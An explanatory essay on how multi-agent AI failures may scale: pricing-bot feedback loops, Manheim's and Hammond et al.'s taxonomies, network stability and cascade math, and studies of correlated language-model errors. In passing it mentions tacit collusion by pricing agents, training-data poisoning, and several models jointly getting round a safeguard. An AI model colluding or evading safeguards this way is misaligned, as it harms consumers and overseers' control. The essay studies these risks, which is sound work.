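# The expected course of multi-agent AI failures as learning systems spread

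## What is a multi-agent failure, and what has been predicted about its course?

A multi-agent failure is a harmful outcome that arises from the interaction of two or more agents and that none of them would have caused alone. An agent here means a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step, such as a program that trades shares or sets a shop's prices. Many agents are also learning systems, which means their behaviour comes from data or feedback, unlike an older kind of program that follows rules somebody wrote.

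Most AI safety research examines whether a single system does what its designers intended. Since the late 2010s, a smaller group of researchers has argued that systems that each do so can still cause harm together, and that such harm will become more common and more serious as learning systems spread.

### Two price rules on Amazon

The mechanism is easiest to see in a small case from the spring of 2011. Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a postdoc in his Berkeley laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, one at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, at $2,198,177.95.

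Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, an increase of almost 27%. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which takes bordeebook's opening $2.2 million to the peak of $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day, evidently because somebody had noticed, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. At one round a day, a climb from about that level to the peak would have taken some fifty days, so both companies may have missed it for seven weeks.

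Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rivals. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying a copy elsewhere. Each rule gives a stable price if the other seller's price is fixed. When both sellers reprice in response to each other, each round multiplies their prices by the product of the two factors. Given profnath's undercut, any markup by bordeebook above roughly 0.17% sends both prices up without limit, and any smaller markup sends them slowly towards zero. Neither seller could have discovered this by testing only its own rule, and neither had built in a check for unreasonable prices.

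These two programs applied fixed multiplications and learned nothing, which shows that interaction failures do not need advanced AI. This also limits what we can infer from the case about learning systems, since a program that learned from its sales would presumably have found that nobody would pay $23 million for the book.

### Manheim's definition and five modes

The best-known general treatment of multi-agent failures is David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in October 2018 and published in a journal in April 2019. It builds on a familiar single-agent problem, Goodhart's law. A designer who cannot measure a goal directly gives the system a metric as a stand-in. When the system optimizes the metric strongly, the metric stops being a good measure of the goal.

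Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had earlier sorted the causes into four types. Noise in the metric can matter more and more at the extremes. The system's model can leave out factors that dominate there. Optimizing the metric can itself move the world into a new regime. Finally, the system can be wrong about what causes what. The later paper examines what happens when other agents do some of the optimizing.

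Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could do well in some scenarios acts in ways that damage its own results because of what one or more other agents have done. The definition doesn't require malice or rule it out. It also makes no assumption about how the agents work, so it covers the Amazon programs, which left each seller with a listing it could not sell. Manheim distinguishes five modes of failure.

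1. Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and the combined change does the damage. Fishing fleets in different regions each watch their local stock, while the total catch passes the point at which the whole population collapses. (The Amazon book also belongs here, in his view.)
2. Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible. Research groups compete for a fixed pool of grants, and the effort that goes into applications comes out of the research, sometimes to the point of a net loss.
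3. Adversarial optimization: an opponent understands the victim's model well enough to pick the situations in which that model does badly. A trader makes real trades to start a price movement, expecting other traders' programs to chase it.
4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake reviews in a rating system are the everyday case.
5. Goal co-option: an opponent controls the machinery on which the victim runs or relies. An attacker who flips a limited number of the labels in a training set can severely degrade the classifier that learns from it.

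Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without ill will, whereas the other modes all involve an opponent who exploits the victim. But a weakness that causes accidents can also be exploited deliberately. Manheim notes that readers of Eisen's post soon suggested abusing such pricing programs to get discounts, since a program that copies quoted prices will also copy a price posted to mislead it.

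Manheim's definition has one large gap, because it counts only harm to the failing agent itself. If two pricing programs settle on a high price and keep it there, both do well by their own measure while shoppers pay more, and the definition doesn't count this as a failure. His paper mentions collusion mostly to note that the five failure modes can keep it from benefiting the colluding agents. The broader definition at the start of this section includes such cases because it counts harm to anyone.

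### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Manheim's paper as the work most similar to it. But the report sorts failures differently, by whether people want the agents to cooperate in the situation at hand and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to cooperate even though cooperation is desirable and their goals are shared or at least compatible. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised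 pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that two drivers can block an ambulance even when each correctly follows the rules it learned, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on real roads, because the experimenters trained the conflict in.

Conflict, in the broad sense used here, occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could be made better for someone without making it worse for anyone else. War and overfishing a lake are both examples. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute, even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

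Collusion is unwanted cooperation at the expense of others. It is tacit when the agents reach it without any agreement or message. Markets are the standard setting, and Hammond and colleagues' main real-world example is pricing programs at German petrol stations.

They then list seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about any of these failures more or less regardless of what the agents want:

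- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not. The owner of a good used car cannot prove its condition, so the buyer walks away and both lose.
- Network effects: a small change in one member of a network, or in who connects to whom, can change how the whole network behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and customers' choices can favour bad habits. An agent that earns its reward by beating others may become spiteful.
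- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can produce runaway loops, endless cycles or chaos. Q-learning, a standard learning method, finds the best policy under modest conditions when a single agent uses it, yet it can circle for ever when several do.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, and agents that bind themselves too firmly may have to carry out threats that help nobody.
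- Emergent agency: a group can acquire abilities or goals that no member has, as when several models that are each safe together get round a safeguard.
- Multi-agent security: many agents can mount an attack together, and an attack on one can spread to the rest.

The authors say that these factors overlap and that the list is not exhaustive. Comparing the definitions gives a rough fit with Manheim's modes.

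| Manheim's mode | Nearest failure in Hammond and colleagues | Risk factors most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Miscoordination or conflict, depending on the agents' goals | Destabilising dynamics, network effects |
| Coordination failure | Miscoordination, or conflict where preferences differ | Information asymmetries, commitment and trust |
| Adversarial optimization | Conflict, unless interests are wholly opposed | Information asymmetries, multi-agent security |
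| Input spoofing and filtering | Conflict, unless interests are wholly opposed | Information asymmetries, multi-agent security |
| Goal co-option | None in particular | Multi-agent security |
| No counterpart | Collusion | Selection pressures, emergent agency |

The two schemes match only loosely because they classify failures differently. Manheim sorts them by how an agent misunderstands the other agents, while Hammond and colleagues sort them by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate. For example, in one of Manheim's toy models, the opponent's goal is the negative of the victim's. Hammond and colleagues leave this case out of their three failures because wholly opposed agents cannot both gain by cooperating, and they discuss such attacks only as a security problem.

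The Amazon book falls into more than one category even within a single scheme. Hammond and colleagues mention it once in a note on algorithmic collusion and again as a simple example of a feedback loop. It surely fits better as a feedback loop, because colluding sellers profit from a high price, and these two had set their prices too high to sell the book at all. Anyone who wants to count failures over time has to settle such questions first, or the totals will depend on how each failure is classified.

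### What the prediction says

Manheim wrote in 2019 that the failures seen so far were "minimally disruptive". He attributed this to the fairly rudimentary agents then in use, since many of his failure modes cause more trouble for sophisticated agents. He predicted that the problems "will inevitably worsen" as the systems grow more complex and people deploy more of them. He wrote that designers and policymakers should expect the problems to "become intractable if deferred", although in his conclusion he said only that the failures are "likely to become more difficult to address". He gave no dates, and said it was unclear how quickly the failures would emerge or whether people would recognise them quickly.

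"Worsen" can mean at least four things here, and they need different evidence.

The least demanding reading of the prediction is that there will be more incidents. The number of incidents is exposure multiplied by the incident rate. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as the number of interactions between agents, and the incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. If exposure grows and the rate stays the same, the number of incidents rises. Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare in early 2025, but expected exposure to grow because autonomous, adaptive agents give their owners a competitive advantage and because wider use brings more agents into contact.

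A stronger reading is that the rate of failure per interaction will rise. Manheim claims this, at least in part: "more sophisticated models will be more likely to trigger them." But the rate need not change in the same way for every kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, while conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want.

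Severity is the harm done by one incident. It depends a good deal on how far a failure spreads. Coupling is the strength and speed with which a change in one system affects another. When coupling is tight, one failure may set off others in a chain, or cascade. The branching ratio is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Chains tend to die out when the ratio is below one and can keep growing when it is above one. Systems can also fail together without a chain. In a correlated failure, many systems fail at the same time because they share a model, data, a provider or a trigger. In herding, many agents take the same action at once because they copy one another or reason alike. Tighter coupling could make the rare bad event far worse even if the rate of incidents fell every year.

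Manheim wrote that multi-agent failures were already happening "largely unnoticed", which is in slight tension with his judgment that they were mild. If the failures people noticed were mild, that is weak evidence about the ones they missed, although a catastrophe would be hard to miss. People noticed the Amazon loop because it produced an absurd price on a public page. If the two factors had multiplied to 1.001, the price would have risen by 0.1% a day, or about 44% in a year, and nobody would have written a blog post about it. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't because of intervention or chance, are even easier to overlook.

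A hypothetical example shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose that agents interact a million times in one year and 100 of those interactions go wrong. Some years later, they interact ten million times in a year, and the incident rate has fallen to 40 per million. Each interaction is now much safer, but the number of incidents has risen to 400. If observers caught half of the incidents at the start but only a tenth later on, the recorded count would fall from 50 to 40. Both the recorded count and the incident rate would have fallen, while the number of people affected might have quadrupled. These figures also don't measure severity, since 399 of the 400 incidents could be absurd prices and the other a stopped payment network.

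Manheim also warns that the failures may become intractable, because once unsafe systems are in wide use, safer designs that arrive later could not stop the failures without a recall. This could be true even if the failures stayed rare.

### Why "unavoidable" does not mean "growing"

Manheim supports his forecast by arguing that multi-agent failures are "in some senses unavoidable". Every agent works from a simplified model of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby's result in cybernetics implies that a controller whose model is simpler than the system it controls will control it imperfectly. An agent's surroundings also include other agents, which are modelling it in turn.

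He uses poker to illustrate the scale. Ignoring betting, he counts about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations in two-player Texas Hold'em, 3.3 × 10¹⁵ with three players and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ with four, so each extra player multiplies the total more than a thousandfold. Betting adds the harder task of working out what the others' bets reveal and which are bluffs. Players can represent all of that only by using rules of thumb, which fail in some situations.

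The argument is sound, but it establishes only that the incident rate will not reach zero where independent agents interact in a complex enough setting. The rate could still halve every year without reaching zero, and the number of incidents would then fall as long as exposure less than doubled each year. Manheim writes that the failures are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated", which is consistent with the argument if it means that people can prevent any particular failure but not the whole class.

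So the limits of models are not enough to show that these failures will worsen rather than just continue. For them to worsen, either exposure must grow faster than safeguards and experience reduce the failure rate, or sophistication must raise the rate or the severity. Manheim asserts that sophistication has this effect and gives reasons, but in 2019 he had few sophisticated agents to observe. The Amazon case, though only one example, suggests that sophistication could instead lower the rate, because the two programs failed through being too simple to detect what they were doing.

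## Why might failures grow faster than the number of systems?

Manheim predicted that multi-agent failures will worsen as people deploy more systems, but he did not say how fast. If failures grew in proportion to the number of agents, they would be fairly easy to plan for, because doubling the agents would double the failures. Several mechanisms could make the failures, or the harm from them, grow faster than that. Each has a simple formula that makes it fairly easy to see when the mechanism stops working.

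### More agents make many more pairs

A failure between two agents can happen only if they interact. The number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n agents, grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents can form 499,500, so 100 times as many agents can form 11,100 times as many pairs.

Suppose each pair of agents has one chance in 100,000 of going wrong in a year. With 10 agents, we should expect one failure in about 2,200 years. With 1,000 agents, we should expect about five every year, although no agent has become worse. The time needed to test every pair grows just as fast. A developer who needs one minute per pair could test all the pairs among 10 agents in 45 minutes, but would need almost a year for 1,000 agents. Some failures require three agents, and 1,000 agents make about 166 million groups of three.

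All this assumes that every agent can meet every other, but a delivery robot in Oslo will probably never interact with a trading program in Tokyo. If each of n agents has a fixed number of contacts, k, there are only nk/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to n. With 20 contacts each, 1,000 agents form 10,000 pairs and 10,000 agents form 100,000. If all 10,000 agents were in contact with each other, they would form almost 50 million. Time also limits interactions. If each agent can complete 50 deals a day, the total number of deals grows only in proportion to the number of agents, even if they change partners daily.

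Agents are less likely to have a fixed number of contacts where they affect each other without dealing directly. On an open market, each order can move a price that all the other agents read, so in effect every agent is in contact with every other. The two Amazon sellers whose programs drove a book's price to $23 million presumably never exchanged a message. Programs may also be less limited than people in how many contacts they keep, since each extra contact adds little work for a program.

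### A total can pass a limit

Manheim describes a toy model that he calls catastrophic threshold failure. Several agents work towards a shared goal. Each controls one variable, xᵢ, and none can see the variables of the others. The goal improves as the sum of the variables rises, but only up to a threshold T:

- G = a + Σxᵢ while the sum is at most T
- G = a − Σxᵢ once the sum is above T

Manheim gives no numbers, so suppose that a is 0, each agent adds 4 units and the threshold is 100. With twenty-five agents, the sum is 100 and the goal reaches its maximum of 100. A twenty-sixth agent, identical to the others, raises the sum to 104, and the goal falls to −104. Each agent contributes only 4% of the threshold, so testing one agent, or even ten together, would not have revealed the danger.

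Experience would not have helped much either. Somebody who watched the number of agents grow from 1 to 25 would have seen the result improve by the same amount each time, and would probably have concluded that adding agents is safe. Manheim notes that people often don't notice such limits until something breaks.

The mechanism requires the agents' contributions to add up in the same direction. If each agent adds or subtracts 4 units at random, the sum averages zero and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of agents, so it would take 625 agents for the typical size to reach 100. The mechanism also fails if the agents can see the total and respond to it. If 26 agents each cut back to 3.8 units, their total is 98.8, which is below the limit. Fishing quotas work in roughly this way when people know how much the stock can bear. The limit may also rise, because operators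 of a busy system often add capacity before it overloads.

### A large network can lose its balance

A network of agents can also become unstable even when there is no limit on any total. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large ecosystem would recover from a small disturbance, such as a bad year for one species. His model applies to any set of parts that restrain themselves and affect one another, whether or not they are animals.

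Jacquet et al. (2016) define S as the number of species, C as the probability that any two of them interact, and s as the standard deviation of interaction strength. The model also includes a number for how strongly each species limits its own growth. If this number is set to 1, a randomly assembled network is almost surely stable when s√(SC) is below 1 and almost surely unstable when it is above 1, according to the Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group.

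The square root arises because the pushes on each part partly cancel. Each part receives pushes from about SC other parts, some upwards and some downwards, so their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. A part pushed off balance also tends to return by itself. The disturbance dies out if the combined push is weaker than this tendency, and grows as it travels round the network if the push is stronger.

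Take s = 0.3 and C = 0.1. With 100 parts the value is 0.95, so the network recovers from small disturbances. With 120 parts it is 1.04, and the network does not recover, even though each part is as stable as before. The limit is 111 parts. Tighter coupling can also destabilize a network, even if no agents are added. If the share of pairs that interact rises from 10% to 12%, the value for 100 parts is also 1.04, and if s instead rises from 0.30 to 0.32, it is 1.01.

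But SC is the average number of contacts per part. If each agent keeps 10 contacts, SC stays at 10 and the value at 0.95, whether the network has 100 agents or a million. A growing network gets closer to May's limit only if its agents also gain contacts or affect each other more strongly.

Tropical forests and coral reefs are complex yet persist, as Jacquet et al. point out, and the Allesina Lab calls May's result difficult to reconcile with the diversity of real ecosystems. Part of the explanation is that real networks aren't random. Allesina and Tang (2012) calculated separate limits for different kinds of relationship. When one species eats another, their effects on each other have opposite signs (more hares mean more lynxes, but more lynxes mean fewer hares), which damps disturbances. In the formula, this multiplies s√(SC) by a factor below 1. If the interaction strengths follow a normal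 distribution, the factor is about 0.36, which would raise the limit in the example from 111 parts to about 841.

Predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large and still stable if predator and prey are tightly coupled, according to the abstract of Allesina and Tang's *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*. But they also found that competition and mutual benefit make a network less stable, as does giving a predator-prey network the structure of a realistic food web.

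Agents could have either kind of relationship. A buyer and a seller resemble predator and prey, because higher demand raises the price and a higher price lowers demand. The two Amazon programs were closer to mutual benefit, since a rise in either price raised the other. Dividing a network into blocks can also make it more stable. May noted that random 12-species models with 15% of the possible links are practically never stable. If the species are split into three separate groups of four, with roughly the same number of links but only within groups, 35% of the models are stable.

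Structure can therefore protect a large network, but there is no particular reason to expect protective structure in networks of AI agents. In ecosystems, unstable arrangements have had a very long time to disappear, whereas companies connect agents wherever it seems useful. "Unstable" here means only that a small disturbance grows at first. The network may then collapse, settle into a new balance, or swing back and forth within tolerable bounds.

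### One failure can trigger others

Suppose each failure directly triggers m further failures on average, where m is the branching ratio. The first failure then leads to an average of m others, which lead to m² more, so the average total, counting the first failure, is 1 + m + m² + m³ + …. This equals 1/(1 − m) as long as m is below 1. The average total is 2 failures at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9, and 20 at m = 0.95.

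The number of contacts each agent has also affects the total number of failures. If a failing agent has a 5% chance of bringing down each agent it deals with, m is 0.5 with 10 contacts, 0.9 with 18, and 0.95 with 19. The nineteenth contact therefore doubles the average total from 10 failures to 20, although the first ten contacts together raised it only from 1 to 2. With 20 contacts, m reaches 1 and the formula no longer applies, because the average total in an unlimited network would be infinite.

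The size of a cascade can vary widely around the average of 10 failures. If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events, with mean m = 0.9, then about 41% of cascades end with the first failure. The standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average, and it rises to about 87 at m = 0.95. So an operator could see dozens of small, harmless cascades and still have a poor idea of how large the next one might be.

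The formula assumes that m stays the same throughout the cascade. In a real network, m tends to fall as the failure spreads, because an agent that has already failed cannot fail again. Operators may also notice the problem and disconnect the agents that are still working. But m can rise if the survivors have to take over the work of those that failed. Adding agents leaves m unchanged if the existing agents gain no new contacts, so a larger number of agents does not by itself make cascades longer, though it does let a cascade spread further before it runs out of agents. Researchers can estimate m from records of real events, as some have done for financial markets.

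### Similar agents fail on the same day

Similarity between agents need not change the average number of failures, but it changes how they are distributed over time.

Suppose each of n agents fails on a given day with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The average number of failures a day is np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around the average, is

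np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

With 1,000 agents and p = 0.01, an average of 10 agents fail each day. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 3, so between 4 and 16 agents fail on most days. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32.

The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 has to come from rare, very bad days. For example, about 7 agents might fail on each of 99 days and about 323 on the one remaining day, for an average of 10. Someone who watched these agents for two months would more likely than not see only quiet days and conclude that the agents were more reliable than they are.

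Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by n − 1. If the number of agents rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and r stays at 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 315, compared with about 10 for independent failures. So adding agents makes the group more predictable if they fail independently, but hardly does if their failures are correlated.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the same mathematics to a group's average action. If v is the variance of one agent's action, the variance of the average over N agents is (1 − r)v/N + rv. The first term shrinks as N grows, but rv stays, so adding agents cannot average away the variation they share. They had seven language models respond to 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that corrected a wrong price. The remaining behaviour had a variance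 of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010.

People can end up with similar agents by making sensible choices. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same rule. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared rule can look best to each user and still reduce overall welfare, because it introduces correlated failures that noisier, independent judgments would avoid.

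Suppose ten banks each have their own fraud detector, which misses a new kind of fraud with probability 2%, independently of the others. If they all switch to a shared detector that misses it with probability 1%, the expected number of failures falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the probability that all ten fail together rises from practically zero to 1%. If a joint failure does more extra harm than ten ordinary failures, the switch leaves the public worse off, even though it was the right choice for each bank.

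This argument depends on failures doing more harm when they happen close together. If 323 failures in one day did as much damage as 323 failures over a month, the higher variance would not raise the expected harm. That is nearly true of some failures, but not of those in payment systems or power grids, where customers rely on other suppliers to step in when one fails.

Similarity can also help. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models with people in simple games. Even when the game didn't reward players for matching or differing, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. The models did far better than people when the game rewarded choosing the same action, and far worse when it rewarded choosing different ones. This fits the ambulance experiment by Hammond and colleagues, in which the drivers blocked the road because they had learned different rules.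 Greater similarity should therefore reduce some kinds of miscoordination but increase crowding and joint failure.

### How alike are today's models?

Since 2025, a good deal of research has tried to measure r for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% from random guessing.

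Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

This agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong. It leaves out how often they err on the same question, so it is not the r of the variance formula. Kim and colleagues also simulated a consequence of similarity that is easier to interpret. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With language models, around 20% got none. Competent screeners would presumably all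 have rejected some of these applicants, so not all of the 20% reflects shared error.

Models also seem to give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per model to each one. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers paired at random, regardless of request, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

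Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike in this comparison even if their ideas are different. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% already scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect survived. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real. Choosing the same metaphor is also not an error, so these results are better evidence about herding than about joint failure.

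Several studies from 2026 measure something much closer to r. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They made ten judges by giving each of five small models two styles of instruction. Over 1,133 decisions, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. The factor 1 + (n − 1)r is then about 2.85, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

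In a test of 400 decisions, three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68. Using models from different companies made little difference. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small one, it was only 0.07.

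Similar figures come from quite different tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

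*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities, and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the variance formula to five models that voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The variance would have been 0.38 if the votes were independent, but it was 1.17, which gives an r of about 0.52. However, this is a correlation between votes, which agree partly because they are correct.

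In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters face surprises too.

The value of r for a pair of models varies by task, so anyone using the formula needs a figure for the task at hand. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a group of models whose deviations over 62 tasks correlated at 0.90 on average, but Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12. In the forecasting test, the same two families correlated at 0.74.

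The table shows how some of these correlations would affect the 1,000 agents that each fail with probability 0.01, if every pair had the same correlation. The average is 10 failures in every case.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of failures | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Independent agents, for comparison |
| 0.12 | 35 | Claude and Gemini, 62 tasks (*Response drift across frontier large language models*) |
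| 0.21 | 46 | Ten judges made from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| 0.39 | 62 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) |
| 0.56 | 74 | Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) |
| 0.77 | 87 | Three models on forecasting questions (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) |

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Some of this correlation may come from the questions rather than from any likeness between the models, just as two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest question in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, but allowed each question to have its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain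 away any pattern of agreement. Any measure of how much "too alike" the models are therefore depends on the baseline chosen.

By contrast, the second experiment by Jo and colleagues showed that their method can miss shared errors. They had estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look difficult, and the blind spot doesn't show up in the result. To show this, they trained 40 random forests, a standard type of prediction program, which should make similar errors because they work in similar ways. They found no excess correlation when they analysed the forests alone. It appeared only after they added other types of program to the comparison.

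It is therefore better to measure difficulty from outside the group, as two of the studies did. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators. His panel's majority was right 72% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap. Even with a finer measure of difficulty and two further datasets, it explained at most about a third. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of small models. Controlling for these barely changed the correlation among the leading models' errors on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Both measures are imperfect, because a question can be easy for people or small models and hard for every large one, but the results suggest that difficulty alone doesn't explain why the leading models tend to err together.

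Differences in how models work seem to reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared all 703 pairs among 38 models on ten benchmarks, correcting for wrong answers that most models tend to give. It estimated how differently two models generate text by measuring how much space was saved by compressing their outputs together rather than separately, since texts with common patterns compress well together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared wrong answers averaged 0.17 among the most similar pairs and 0.09 among the most different.

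The variance formula applies whatever causes the errors to coincide, even if 1,000 agents fail on the same day only because that day's problem was too hard for all of them. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Replacing half of the agents with models that work differently would help against a shared blind spot, but not against a problem that defeats every model.

A larger uncertainty is how far these figures apply to deployed agents. Almost all the tests gave every model the same question, while deployed agents mostly handle different cases at different times, so their failures are probably less correlated on an ordinary day than the table suggests. Their failures become more correlated when something reaches all of them at once, such as a market crash or a widespread malicious message. Many deployed agents are also copies of the same few models, and copies make more similar errors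 than different models do. Agents with nothing else in common can still fail together if they rely on the same cloud provider.

### Contacts, coupling and similarity

The formulas show that failures can increase abruptly even when no individual agent changes, but not that this happens whenever the number of agents rises. Suppose the number rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while each agent keeps 10 contacts and affects them as strongly as before. The number of pairs in contact also rises tenfold, but May's value stays at 0.95 and the branching ratio at 0.5. Harm could still grow faster than the number of agents, but only if some total passes a limit or similar agents fail together.

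Suppose instead that the original 100 agents double their contacts from 10 to 20. The number of pairs only doubles, but May's value rises from 0.95 to 1.34, well into the unstable range. If a failure has a 5% chance of passing to each contact, the branching ratio rises from 0.5 to 1. In this example, doubling the contacts of 100 agents is much more dangerous than adding 900 agents.

The number of deployed agents is therefore a poor guide to the danger. To predict how failures will grow, researchers have to measure how many others each agent affects, how strongly it affects them, and how often agents err together when they face the same event. They have made some progress on measuring shared errors with test questions. The other two depend on where the agents work, so researchers will have to measure them separately for each market, network or platform.

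## Do more capable agents fail together more often or less?

The formulas above hold each agent's capability fixed while the number of agents, their contacts or their similarity changes, but real agents improve from year to year. This improvement could offset some of the growth in exposure if more capable agents fail together less often, but it would add to the problem if they fail together more often.

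### Two opposite expectations

Manheim expects more sophisticated agents to trigger more of these failures because an agent that optimizes harder moves further from the situations its simplified model was fitted to. It also changes the system that the other agents have modelled more. A weak agent may never reach the situations where its model breaks down. Each agent also has to predict the others, which presumably becomes harder as they become more complex.

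Manheim's paper also contains part of the case against this view. He writes that agents with more accurate models of their opponents will manipulate simple agents, and that older and slower systems are easy victims. Both remarks concern the gap in ability between agents. If all the agents in a market improved at the same pace, that gap would stay the same, and this part of his argument would give no reason to expect more victims. He also accepts that groups of agents can come to cooperate on their own, although he thinks the conditions for this are not well understood.

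More capable agents may instead fail together less often. Two agents with compatible goals can still fail if they cannot explain what they intend, do not foresee what the other will do, or forget what they agreed. Better language models should make these mistakes less often. GovSim, the 2024 test with shared fisheries and pastures, supports this view. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures in GovSim came from an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. When Nguyen and colleagues later had agents consider future consequences explicitly, the agents managed the resource more sustainably.

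To decide between these views, researchers have to compare weaker and stronger models on the same task. Testing a single generation of models can show that a failure is possible, but not whether it is becoming more common.

### Teams that share a goal

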